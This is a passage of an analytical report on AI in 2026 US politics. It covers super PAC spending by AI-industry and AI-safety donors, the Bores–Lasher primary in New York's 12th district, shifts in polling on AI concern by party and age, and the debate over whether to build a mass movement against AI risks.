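Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, lists $5.29 million in personal donations by Anthropic employees to AI-related committees and candidates. Six contributions to Public First make up $3.15 million of this. One researcher gave all $790,000 that Anthropic staff donated to DREAM NYC, a super PAC formed to support Alex Bores. Employees also gave $360,000 to AnthroPAC, an ordinary PAC that the company set up in April to support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up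 PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Smaller sums went directly to candidates. A dollar given this way is worth more to a candidate than a dollar given to a super PAC, because the campaign decides how to spend it and by law pays lower television rates. Transformer suggested as much in the title of its article *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic staff made 80 contributions to Bores, averaging about $3,300, close to the legal limit for one election. By comparison, the average ActBlue gift in the study of heat waves was $13.

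These donors are hard to fit into Yandle's scheme because the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. An Anthropic engineer who gives $3,500 to an author of AI safety laws may believe that AI could kill everyone and may also own shares in a company that can afford to obey those laws.

### The LessWrong donors

Bores raised $1.2 million on 20 October 2025, the first day of his campaign. Some of it came through LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry that AI could end human life. Supporters there urged readers to give the legal maximum of $7,000 that day, because campaigns publicise their first-day totals to win endorsements. About 170 donations of that size would total $1.2 million.

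The arithmetic that circulated on the forum helps to explain why people who fear extinction give so much. One estimate was that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that his election would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in 5,000. On those numbers, a $7,000 gift reduces the risk by about one in six million:

(7,000 ÷ 85,000) × 0.01 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.00000016

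If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the gift saves about 1,300 lives on average, at roughly $5 each. Both inputs are guesses, and nobody could ever check the one-in-5,000 figure. But even if the estimate of lives saved is a hundred times too high, each life would cost about $500 to save, which is very cheap by any charity's standards. This calculation puts numbers on the argument in Olson's footnote about utopian movements.

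The expected return on donations fell as more money entered the race. By April 2026 the forum's estimate was that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes, or $700 per vote. Volunteering looked like better value, with one extra vote for every five to ten hours spent canvassing strangers and perhaps one for every hour spent talking to friends in the district.

### How much of this was public concern?

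Very little of the money came from the majority who say in polls that they worry about AI. Leading the Future relied on a few rich people in technology. Three-quarters of Bores's donations came from outside New York, in large part from wealthy AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. People who give the maximum to a stranger in another state because of one bill are an issue public, but a small one, and their main worry, extinction, is unusual.

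Guardrails Alliance came closer to raising money from ordinary people's concern about AI. Democratic organisers launched the super PAC in June 2026 with donations from technology workers, unions and parents, and said it would take no money from large corporations. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its size at $5 million. Two weeks later the PAC reported less than $400,000 in hand, and it entered the Manhattan race only days before the vote.

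Public concern could also substitute for donations. Carson has long admitted that his side has far less money than Leading the Future, but argues that it needs less because the public already agrees with it. This is a fair argument about which messages will work, but it doesn't show that voters care enough about AI to choose a candidate because of it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, skipped federal races and paid for committees that support friendly candidates in the states, where legislators have written most of the AI laws. Particle News, which summarises press reports, puts the funding at $45 million for one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $65 million for newer committees split by party, though the two figures may overlap. By around the end of the spring primaries, an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, had found only $1.9 million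 of spending by Meta's committees. State records are scattered and slow, so that count is probably too low.

### Advertisements about something else

Most of Leading the Future's advertisements are about immigration, Donald Trump or health care, depending on the district, and do not mention AI. Fairshake had done the same with crypto. The approach makes sense for a group whose cause is unpopular and whose audience cares more about other issues, but it means that a win doesn't show what voters think about AI policy.

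Leading the Future's attacks on Bores also avoided AI policy. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, had expected this, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is deeply unpopular with Manhattan Democrats. But one of Leading the Future's own announced donors was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

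The attack still had some substance. Bores said he had left Palantir over its ICE contracts, but Transformer, citing *Politico*, reported that he had kept some of its stock until January 2026, three months into his campaign. He made between $1,000 and $2,500 on the sale, and the proceeds went to immigrant rights groups.

Public First's early advertisements did mention technology, but they focused on children and China. In February Public First Action praised Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety. Defending Our Values praised Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Neither advertisement was about extinction, the worry that had led many of the donors to give.

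The Blackburn advertisement also promoted her TRUMP America AI Act, a bill to write the president's call for a national AI framework into law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. This was an odd choice for Public First Action, which opposes preemption. The group seems to have valued an ally on children's safety more than agreement on preemption. It also sent candidates a questionnaire on transparency, children, jobs, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules, partly to make AI a standard campaign topic.

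### Build American AI

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, tries to shape public opinion between elections. It launched in October 2025 to run advertisements for federal AI rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It also recruits supporters through paid outreach and presents them as a grassroots movement. Its supporter list is weak evidence of public feeling, because the group can lengthen it by buying more advertising and because giving an email address takes even less effort than signing a petition.

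In May 2026 journalists reported that Build American AI was paying TikTok influencers to describe Chinese AI as a threat. In June a watchdog group linked it to social media accounts that pretended to belong to AI critics, one of which posted pro-China opinions and memes about violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy, but did not deny the link. Some of the most alarming AI critics on social media in this period may therefore have been invented by their opponents.

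### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The first primaries, in March 2026, showed the two networks choosing candidates in opposite ways.

| Candidate | Race | Backed by | Reported spending | Result in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas, US House | Leading the Future | $747,550 | Won outright |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas, US House | Leading the Future | $511,025 | Won outright |
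| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,067 | Won by about five points |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, 4th district | Public First | $1.62 million | Won narrowly |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Alexandra Mealer (R), Colin Allred (D) | Texas, US House | Public First | Not reported by March | Run-offs |

Gober and Steinmann both had Trump's endorsement and won more than half the vote, enough to avoid a run-off in Texas, so they would almost certainly have won without help. Transformer concluded that Leading the Future was taking credit for candidates who were sure to win, while Public First was spending where it might change the result.

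Neither approach is obviously better. Money spent on a certain winner changes no votes, but it may earn gratitude and a reputation for winning, which Fairshake turned into influence. Spending on close races can win seats, but some of the candidates will lose. Public First's choices were also less principled than they sounded. Allred and Mealer had said very little in public about AI, though the group told Transformer that both had expressed strong views privately. Foushee was an incumbent who had already received this kind of support in 2022, when Protect Our Future, the pandemic committee, helped her win her seat.

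In the Illinois primaries, Leading the Future spent heavily on Democrats through Think Big, which paid about $1.4 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million to support Melissa Bean, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Both were former members of Congress trying to return, and voters already knew their names. According to Transformer, Illinois Democrats seemed happy to take the money, in keeping with the state party's friendliness towards technology companies. In New York, by contrast, Democrats used ties to the same donors as a line of attack.

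By late June, Leading the Future had supported candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By early July, 38 per cent of its network's spending had gone to support Republicans, 29 per cent to support Democrats and the remaining 33 per cent to oppose one candidate, the Democrat Bores.

### New York's 12th district

Jerry Nadler, who had represented parts of New York City in Congress for more than 30 years, was retiring. His seat was safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul both endorsed Micah Lasher, a state legislator who was Nadler's protégé and had been Hochul's policy director. The other well-known candidate was Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy.

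Bores was the AI safety candidate. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent testing for the most advanced models, and contingency plans that might include a way to shut AI down in a catastrophe. In April he also addressed job loss, a much more common fear than extinction, by proposing a tax on AI use and a public stake in AI companies to pay people who lost their jobs.

Leading the Future seems to have wanted to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake had of Sherrod Brown. Its advertisements against Bores led AI safety groups to support him far more than they might have otherwise. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists the main spenders.

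| Spender | Source of money | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers, effective altruists and AI safety supporters | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Think Big | Leading the Future network | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
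| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | His own fortune | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of the companies that had paid for Fairshake. He was now using a Fairshake-style committee against another one.

Nearly $10 million of the Jobs and Democracy money came from Public First Action, which doesn't name its donors. Most of the rest came through Public First's lead super PAC. Voters therefore could not find out who was paying for the pro-Bores campaign, even though Bores was running against the secret influence of money on AI policy. The same criticism could apply to Build American AI.

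With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35. Schlossberg came a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He meant Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company had officially paid for any of the election advertising with its own money.

### Why Bores lost

The simplest explanation is that Lasher was always likely to win. The outgoing congressman and the governor backed him in a district where the party establishment is strong. When Leading the Future entered the race, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put his chances at 61 per cent and Bores's at 10 per cent.

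Another explanation for Bores's loss is Bloomberg's money. He spent more for Lasher than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and his name matters to Manhattan voters. Accounts that describe the race as a contest between two AI camps tend to leave him out. His $10 million and the $8 million of attacks on Bores bring the outside spending that helped Lasher to about $18 million, against $19 million for Bores. On those figures, a large gap in outside spending does not explain why Bores lost.

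The attacks may even have helped him. Leading the Future turned a local primary into a national story about billionaires trying to stop a state legislator, and much of the coverage was favourable. Bores's price on Kalshi rose from 10 to 31 per cent by the day before the vote. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the combined price of the candidates other than Bores and Lasher fell from 29 per cent in November to 1 per cent, so somebody had to gain. Lasher's price also rose, to 68 per cent, but Bores took about three-quarters of what the others lost.

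Polls show a similar pattern until May. In April, an independent poll had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and a few had him ahead. Much of the pro-safety money arrived in the last weeks, and he then lost by four points. That money may have done little, or it may have offset Bloomberg's spending and the attacks. It may also have hurt him, because he had told voters that AI billionaires were trying to buy the seat, and then a larger amount of AI money came in on his own side.

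If one voter in 50 had switched from Lasher to Bores, the two would have tied, so any of these explanations could account for the deciding votes. Nobody randomly assigned the advertising, and there is only one such race to study. Since campaigns can persuade primary voters, it would be surprising if $27 million had no effect, but it may have moved some voters toward each candidate.

As a test of whether AI can win votes, the result was poor but not terrible for Bores's side. He ran on AI, started as an outsider and won more than a third of the vote. But Lasher did not oppose him on the subject, and supported a national moratorium on building data centres, limits on government surveillance with AI, and insurance for workers whose wages fall. Voters worried about AI could choose either man, because the two differed on the issue mostly in emphasis.

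That also made the victory awkward for Leading the Future. Its statement after the vote listed its policy goals and did not boast about defeating Bores. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Public First didn't get what it wanted either. According to Kovacevich, it wanted to be able to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Kovacevich, like Molly White, saw the spending partly as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that it would attack anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First that it would help them. The sums in this race alone would not frighten a legislator, since Bores attracted more than twice as much support as opposition. But the pro-safety groups had spent about two-thirds of their money for the year so far on him. At the end of June, Public First's super PACs had about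 $2.1 million left against Leading the Future's $31.5 million, although Public First Action could send them more. Kovacevich told Rogelberg he doubted there would be another battle like it, so the next legislator to write an AI safety law could be attacked without getting similar help.

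## 2026: how AI rose among voters' priorities, and the dispute over pushing it higher

Alex Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, who agreed with him about most of AI policy. Lasher had little to gain by disagreeing, because most voters were already uneasy about AI. During 2026, AI also seems to have risen among voters' priorities. People who wanted AI regulated then disagreed about whether to try to raise it further. Some thought only a mass movement could outweigh the industry's money, and others thought a mass movement would lead to bad laws.

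### Concern levelled off, and the parties swapped places

The longest record of opinion comes from Pew's question about whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited. The table shows the percentage who answered "more concerned". The figures are from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

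| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

Almost the whole increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. The total has hardly changed since, even as the midterms approached. But after 2023 concern rose ten points among Democrats and fell ten points among Republicans. Republicans were the more concerned party by 14 points in 2021, and by June 2026 Democrats were more concerned by seven.

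Most of that movement came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent between 2023 and 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points over the same period. Moderates in both parties did not change significantly. This looks like an early stage of polarisation, because people with strong views tend to follow their party's arguments most closely. The split is still mild, since about half of Republicans remain more concerned than excited.

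Opinion about jobs shifted the same way. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats did.

Among people over 30, concern rose mainly in the first two years of the series. Among those under 30 it kept rising and reached 55 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,488 adults. The share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. In the speech experiment of late 2024, by contrast, the pessimistic message had mainly influenced people over 65.

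Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, while overall concern about AI did not change. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

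### Where AI stood among other issues

The best evidence that AI became more important to voters comes from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. In spring 2026, the firm ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, but AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It had passed guns, climate change, child care, fuel prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

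The share of respondents who named technology in Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem barely rose between January and September 2026. It was 1 per cent in April, August and September and below half a per cent in the other six months.

The two pollsters disagree less than they seem to. Abortion also stood at 1 per cent in Gallup's September poll, and guns were below half a per cent. Both pollsters therefore put AI about level with, or above, two subjects that American politicians have fought over for decades, though few people name any of the three as the country's biggest problem.

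In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion (46 per cent) and gun policy (45 per cent) and just ahead of climate policy (41 per cent). The economy ranked first, with 84 per cent. AI's relative position was similar to its 29th place on the earlier list of 39 issues, as both ranks are roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the way down.

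Other events can change an issue's rank while people worry about it as much as ever, which is what Schattschneider meant about strong conflicts crowding out weak ones. In January, 43 per cent of Americans were very concerned about fuel and energy prices. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that by early October, after the war with Iran had begun, 74 per cent were very concerned about those prices and 50 per cent about AI's role in the economy. AI had overtaken fuel prices in Blue Rose's ranking, but it almost certainly lost that place.

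AI ranks differently again when people are asked what they fear. Chapman University asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the ten greatest fears for the first time in the 2026 survey, conducted that spring. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI harming the economy came seventh. People can be very afraid of something without expecting their vote to affect it, so the survey is better evidence of concern than of salience.

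### How far the parties differed by October

Two polls in the weeks before the midterms covered AI in detail. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). ABC News and the *Washington Post* surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. The table shows their results alongside Pew's.

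| Question | Poll, 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | Pew, June | 71% | 75% | 68% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI is very important to my vote | Pew, October | 44% | 54% | 34% |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/*Post*, October | 57% | 63% | 47% |
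| Government does too little to regulate AI | ABC/*Post*, October | Two-thirds | 80% | 54% |
| Oppose a data centre in my community | ABC/*Post*, October | 72% | 81% | 58% |

Democrats were more worried on every question, but most Republicans also expected fewer jobs, thought AI was moving too fast and wanted more regulation. The gaps in different rows are not strictly comparable, because Pew's June survey groups people who lean towards a party with its members, while ABC reports independents separately. ABC's party groups are therefore more partisan, which tends to widen the gap.

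The 20-point gap over AI's importance to the vote also overstates how partisan the subject had become. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues, which is common for the party out of the White House. In Pew's list, Democratic voters were also more likely than Republican voters to call 12 of the 16 issues very important, and the Democratic share averaged 13 points higher across the whole list. AI ranked ninth among Democratic voters' issues and twelfth among Republican voters'.

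Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the subject, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. In the ABC poll two weeks later, Democrats led by 26 to 19 per cent, after being about level with Republicans in April, and 49 per cent trusted neither. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

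Trump sent Republican voters mixed signals about AI. He wavered over an AI order in May and called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September. But that same month he met technology executives at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Throughout, he resisted any slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

Trump's most loyal supporters seem to have followed him. Eighty per cent of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans were also the group most in favour of building more data centres, at 53 per cent. But people who call themselves MAGA probably approve of most things Trump does. He also can't be the only reason Republican concern fell, because four points of the ten-point drop came by 2024, before he returned to office. In AP-NORC's interviews, which took place after the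 "hoax" remark, 54 per cent of Republicans still said AI was moving too fast.

### What brought people in

Nobody has measured directly what pushed AI up voters' lists. The polls show which worries were growing or widespread, and among whom.

Data centres are probably the biggest cause of new opposition. In May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Annenberg put opposition at only 49 per cent, perhaps because some pollsters offer a neutral answer and others don't. When Pew asked registered voters how they felt about politicians who support building data centres nearby, 61 per cent disliked them, 8 per cent liked them and 31 per cent chose "neither like nor dislike". Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44 per cent disliked such politicians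 and 14 per cent liked them.

Opposition to a nearby data centre was strongest in rural communities, at 78 per cent in the ABC poll, so it brought in people whom AI safety groups and Hollywood unions had not reached. As Olson's argument would suggest, this opposition is also easier to organise than other worries about AI, because a proposed data centre has a specific location and usually needs a local board's approval.

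The worry about electricity bills is harder to trace to AI. Data centres use a lot of power, and utilities that build plants and lines to supply them may pass some of the cost to households. But the sharp rise in concern about energy prices during 2026 followed the war. Some voters probably blamed data centres for bills that had other causes, and candidates campaigning against data centres had no reason to correct them.

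Building unions and residents often disagree about data centres. Unions of electricians, pipefitters and labourers have generally welcomed them because their members do the construction, while neighbours will live with the noise, water use and power lines long after the builders have left. Organised labour is also divided. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, includes construction workers who gain from building data centres, as well as actors and office staff who fear the AI software that runs in them. It can unite its members behind protection from AI layoffs much more easily than behind a ban on data centres.

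Worry about jobs drew in young people and Democrats above all, but it also grew among workers. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who feared technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 per cent. Far more adults, 71 per cent, expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, so most people seem to expect other people to lose their jobs.

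Blue Rose asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI or give technology companies incentives to keep innovating. Nearly 60 per cent chose helping workers, including 67 per cent of 2024 Harris voters and 50 per cent of Trump voters. The wording favoured that option, since the alternative included letting companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Even so, 50 per cent is high support among Trump voters on a question that sets workers against business.

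Parents' groups had become influential in the fight over state AI laws, and chatbots became a new cause for them. In 2026, funding from AI companies became a problem for these groups. Some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Common Sense Media, which had helped defeat the ban on state AI laws, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year for an institute on children's AI safety. That money could pay for more research, but it would give the group's allies reason to doubt its independence.

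Cyberattacks worried the most people. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. Yet the fear has no obvious constituency, because nearly everyone is a possible victim and no group of them is organised around it. It has probably mattered more to officials and security-minded conservatives than to voters. Trump's order, for example, set up tests of models' hacking abilities.

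### How much of it is fear of catastrophe

Pollsters get very different answers about human extinction depending on how they ask. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks later, 33 per cent in the ABC poll said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The second answer is a judgement about likelihood, whereas people can be concerned about a threat they consider unlikely.

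A third of adults is nearly 90 million people, about as many as thought AI had a big chance of making everyday tasks easier. But extinction ranked last among the five risks in the ABC poll, behind hacking, job losses (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and inequality (54 per cent). Forty per cent of Democrats called the risk of extinction high, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

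"Human control" is harder to interpret. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and the answer hardly differed by party. Some were thinking of a machine that resists being switched off, and others perhaps of a person checking a computer's loan decision. The *Los Angeles Times* report quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up *Terminator* but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

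He may be typical. Many people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, but none of these polls shows that many vote on it, and the fastest-growing worries were about work. Warnings from the heads of AI companies, some of whom were by autumn asking for a slowdown, may have changed that a little. No pollster had tracked views on extinction for long enough to tell.

### The case for keeping AI out of the spotlight

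If voters care mostly about jobs and household bills, people who fear an AI catastrophe have to decide whether to ally with them. Anton Leicht's *Seductive Salience*, a widely read essay from spring 2026, argues that they should not do so on the most delicate questions.

He argues that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits spread thinly through the economy, while layoffs are local and visible. The dangers he takes most seriously, such as misuse of AI in hacking and biology, may give no clear warning before they cause harm. Once the public is paying attention, then, it will settle on whichever story is easiest to tell, and voters will blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason.

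Leicht thinks politicians will make this worse by fitting AI into arguments they were already making. Sanders uses it to argue against corporations, and Josh Hawley uses it to argue against big technology companies. How far Congress then goes depends on how well AI can be linked to older grievances and how angry people are about them. People who work on AI policy control neither, so Leicht expects AI policy to be more volatile when AI is a prominent political issue.

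Leicht thinks public attention helps with some AI policies. Large payments to displaced workers, for example, will never pass without public pressure. Attention can also help block policies, as when musicians, populists and people afraid of extinction helped defeat the ban on state AI laws without agreeing on anything else. But he thinks rules for the most advanced models, and international treaties, must be so precise that getting them slightly wrong could do more harm than good. On those subjects, he would like both sides to spend their political money encouraging politicians to talk about something else, at least until the next presidential election.

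The plan has an obvious democratic problem, which Leicht says keeps him up at night. He argues that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let the public judge the result. That reasonably describes how most technical law gets made. The argument is less convincing when both sides work to keep the settlement out of campaigns, partly with money from the companies facing regulation, because voters then can't judge it.

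The plan also depends on companies being willing to compromise. Leicht warns them that if they block every rule, advocates will have no reason to stay quiet, and the laws that follow will be worse for the industry.

The record up to 2026 supports him in part. Newsom signed SB 53 with much less drama than surrounded SB 1047, but the expert report behind SB 53 came out of the SB 1047 fight. New York's RAISE Act had no mass movement behind it, and companies got the governor to weaken it. Polls also support him only in part. Overall concern about AI has been very steady since 2023, but AI's rank among issues depends on wars and prices, and the two parties have switched places on which is more concerned, much as he would expect.

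### The case for a mass movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) made the opposite case in April 2026. It begins with a March protest against the AI race, held outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long history of demonstrations. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly white men.

The article blames the small turnout on the movement's own choices. For years AI safety researchers worked through private meetings, long blog posts and direct contact with executives, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology. Industry lobbyists and populist politicians reached the public first. Private access has not worked well, since the industry can buy more of it.

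The article argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most power over large companies, and that arguments about superintelligence will not mobilize any of these groups. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, said the protests that mattered would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He called these the "symptoms" of one problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives are gathering too much power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is on the other side of the old split between AI ethics and AI safety, but it has made a similar argument, treating AI mainly as a question of who holds power.

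Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it had to bargain. He told Transformer that the safety community's main assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. McCoy replied that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that whichever organised groups turned up would shape the law. Transformer adds that there is not much to lose, because extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic.

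The disagreement is partly about whether one concern about AI would crowd out another. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms, so a person can hold both worries at once. But when legislators bargain over a bill, they trade provisions away and keep the ones whose supporters can hurt them most. On that point Leicht has the stronger argument, unless the safety groups bring something their partners need, as they did in 2025 with lawyers, staff and contacts.

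McCoy's side has the stronger argument about money. Public First had far less cash than Leading the Future by the summer, and a campaign that relies on a few rich donors can lose its funding in one bad year, as the pandemic committee did.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Both sides soon had a bill to argue about. In late March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, at their institute in Berkeley the month before. The bill would have banned the building of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws that did three things:

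- made sure that AI was "safe and effective"
- shared out the economic gains from AI
- stopped AI from raising electricity and other utility prices

It also included broad export controls, meant to keep AI development from simply moving to countries with fewer rules.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the bill poorly thought out. It did not define "safe" or "effective", so it was unclear when the ban should end, and it offered no route to an international treaty. It also applied one remedy to largely unrelated problems. Companies could have kept training models in their existing data centres, and households with high bills would have had to wait for Congress to agree on how to share the profits of AI. According to Bloomberg figures cited by Transformer, almost half of the American data-centre projects planned for the year already faced delay or cancellation, partly because of a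 shortage of electrical equipment.

The bill offered more to some of the groups it was meant to unite than to others. Residents would have got an immediate halt, but it could have ended without any rule on noise or water. Construction unions would have lost work. People worried about extinction would have got a pause, but Hashim judged them "a very junior partner" in the alliance. Sanders talked at length about the risk to humanity when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim wondered whether the concern for safety would survive once Sanders, who was 84, handed the leadership of the left to her.

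The partners also had little trust in each other. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. In North Carolina's 4th district that month, Public First's money had helped Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, so some of the voters whom safety groups needed had reason to resent those groups.

Leicht thinks the bill confirms his argument. He says safety advocates drew in the anti-corporate left with rhetoric that suited it, and got an ineffective version of a bad idea, with almost no chance of passing. He would rather they had worked out what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose on AI and jobs, and offered it before the issue took off. This is a fair assessment of the bill's text, but sponsors of a bill that can't pass usually want attention, and Sanders raised the risk of extinction with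 an audience that had never trusted warnings from technology executives.

Hashim disliked the bill but thought that drawing on populist sentiment might be the only way to get concerns about extinction heard. The strategy would be better judged by whether the threat of such a bill made the industry more willing to accept a milder one. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, which included safety plans and licensed auditors, less than three months later. That fits the idea, but there is no evidence that the bill led to the draft, and the industry had always wanted the draft's override of state law.

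### Violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI, and police reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the man arrested earlier.

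Also that spring, somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre. The attacker left a note against data centres, rather than acting out of fear for humanity's survival as in the other case.

Online, many people with no connection to AI safety celebrated the attack on Altman's house, as others had celebrated the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. These comments are poor evidence of public opinion, since people who find an attack funny are more likely to comment. AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said that violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

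Transformer's article argued that the attack was a reason to organise, because the safety community had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. It pointed out that decades of warnings about climate change had not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. On this view, a frightened young man is less dangerous if he has a union or campaign to join than if he is alone with the argument that everyone will die.

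People wary of a mass movement can cite the same events as a reason for caution. The article concedes that violence against a company can look justified to someone who believes it is about to kill everybody, and a larger audience will contain more people who might act on that belief. The Center for AI Safety had already faced a similar problem. It parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him, after recordings emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want the laboratories shut.

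There are too few cases to support either reading. The Indianapolis shooting weakens the idea that talk of extinction is the main source of danger, because the note was about data centres. But a mass movement carries a risk that private lobbying does not. PauseAI wants as many members as possible, so it runs an open chat server and can't know in advance who will join.

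## November 2026: what the midterm elections showed

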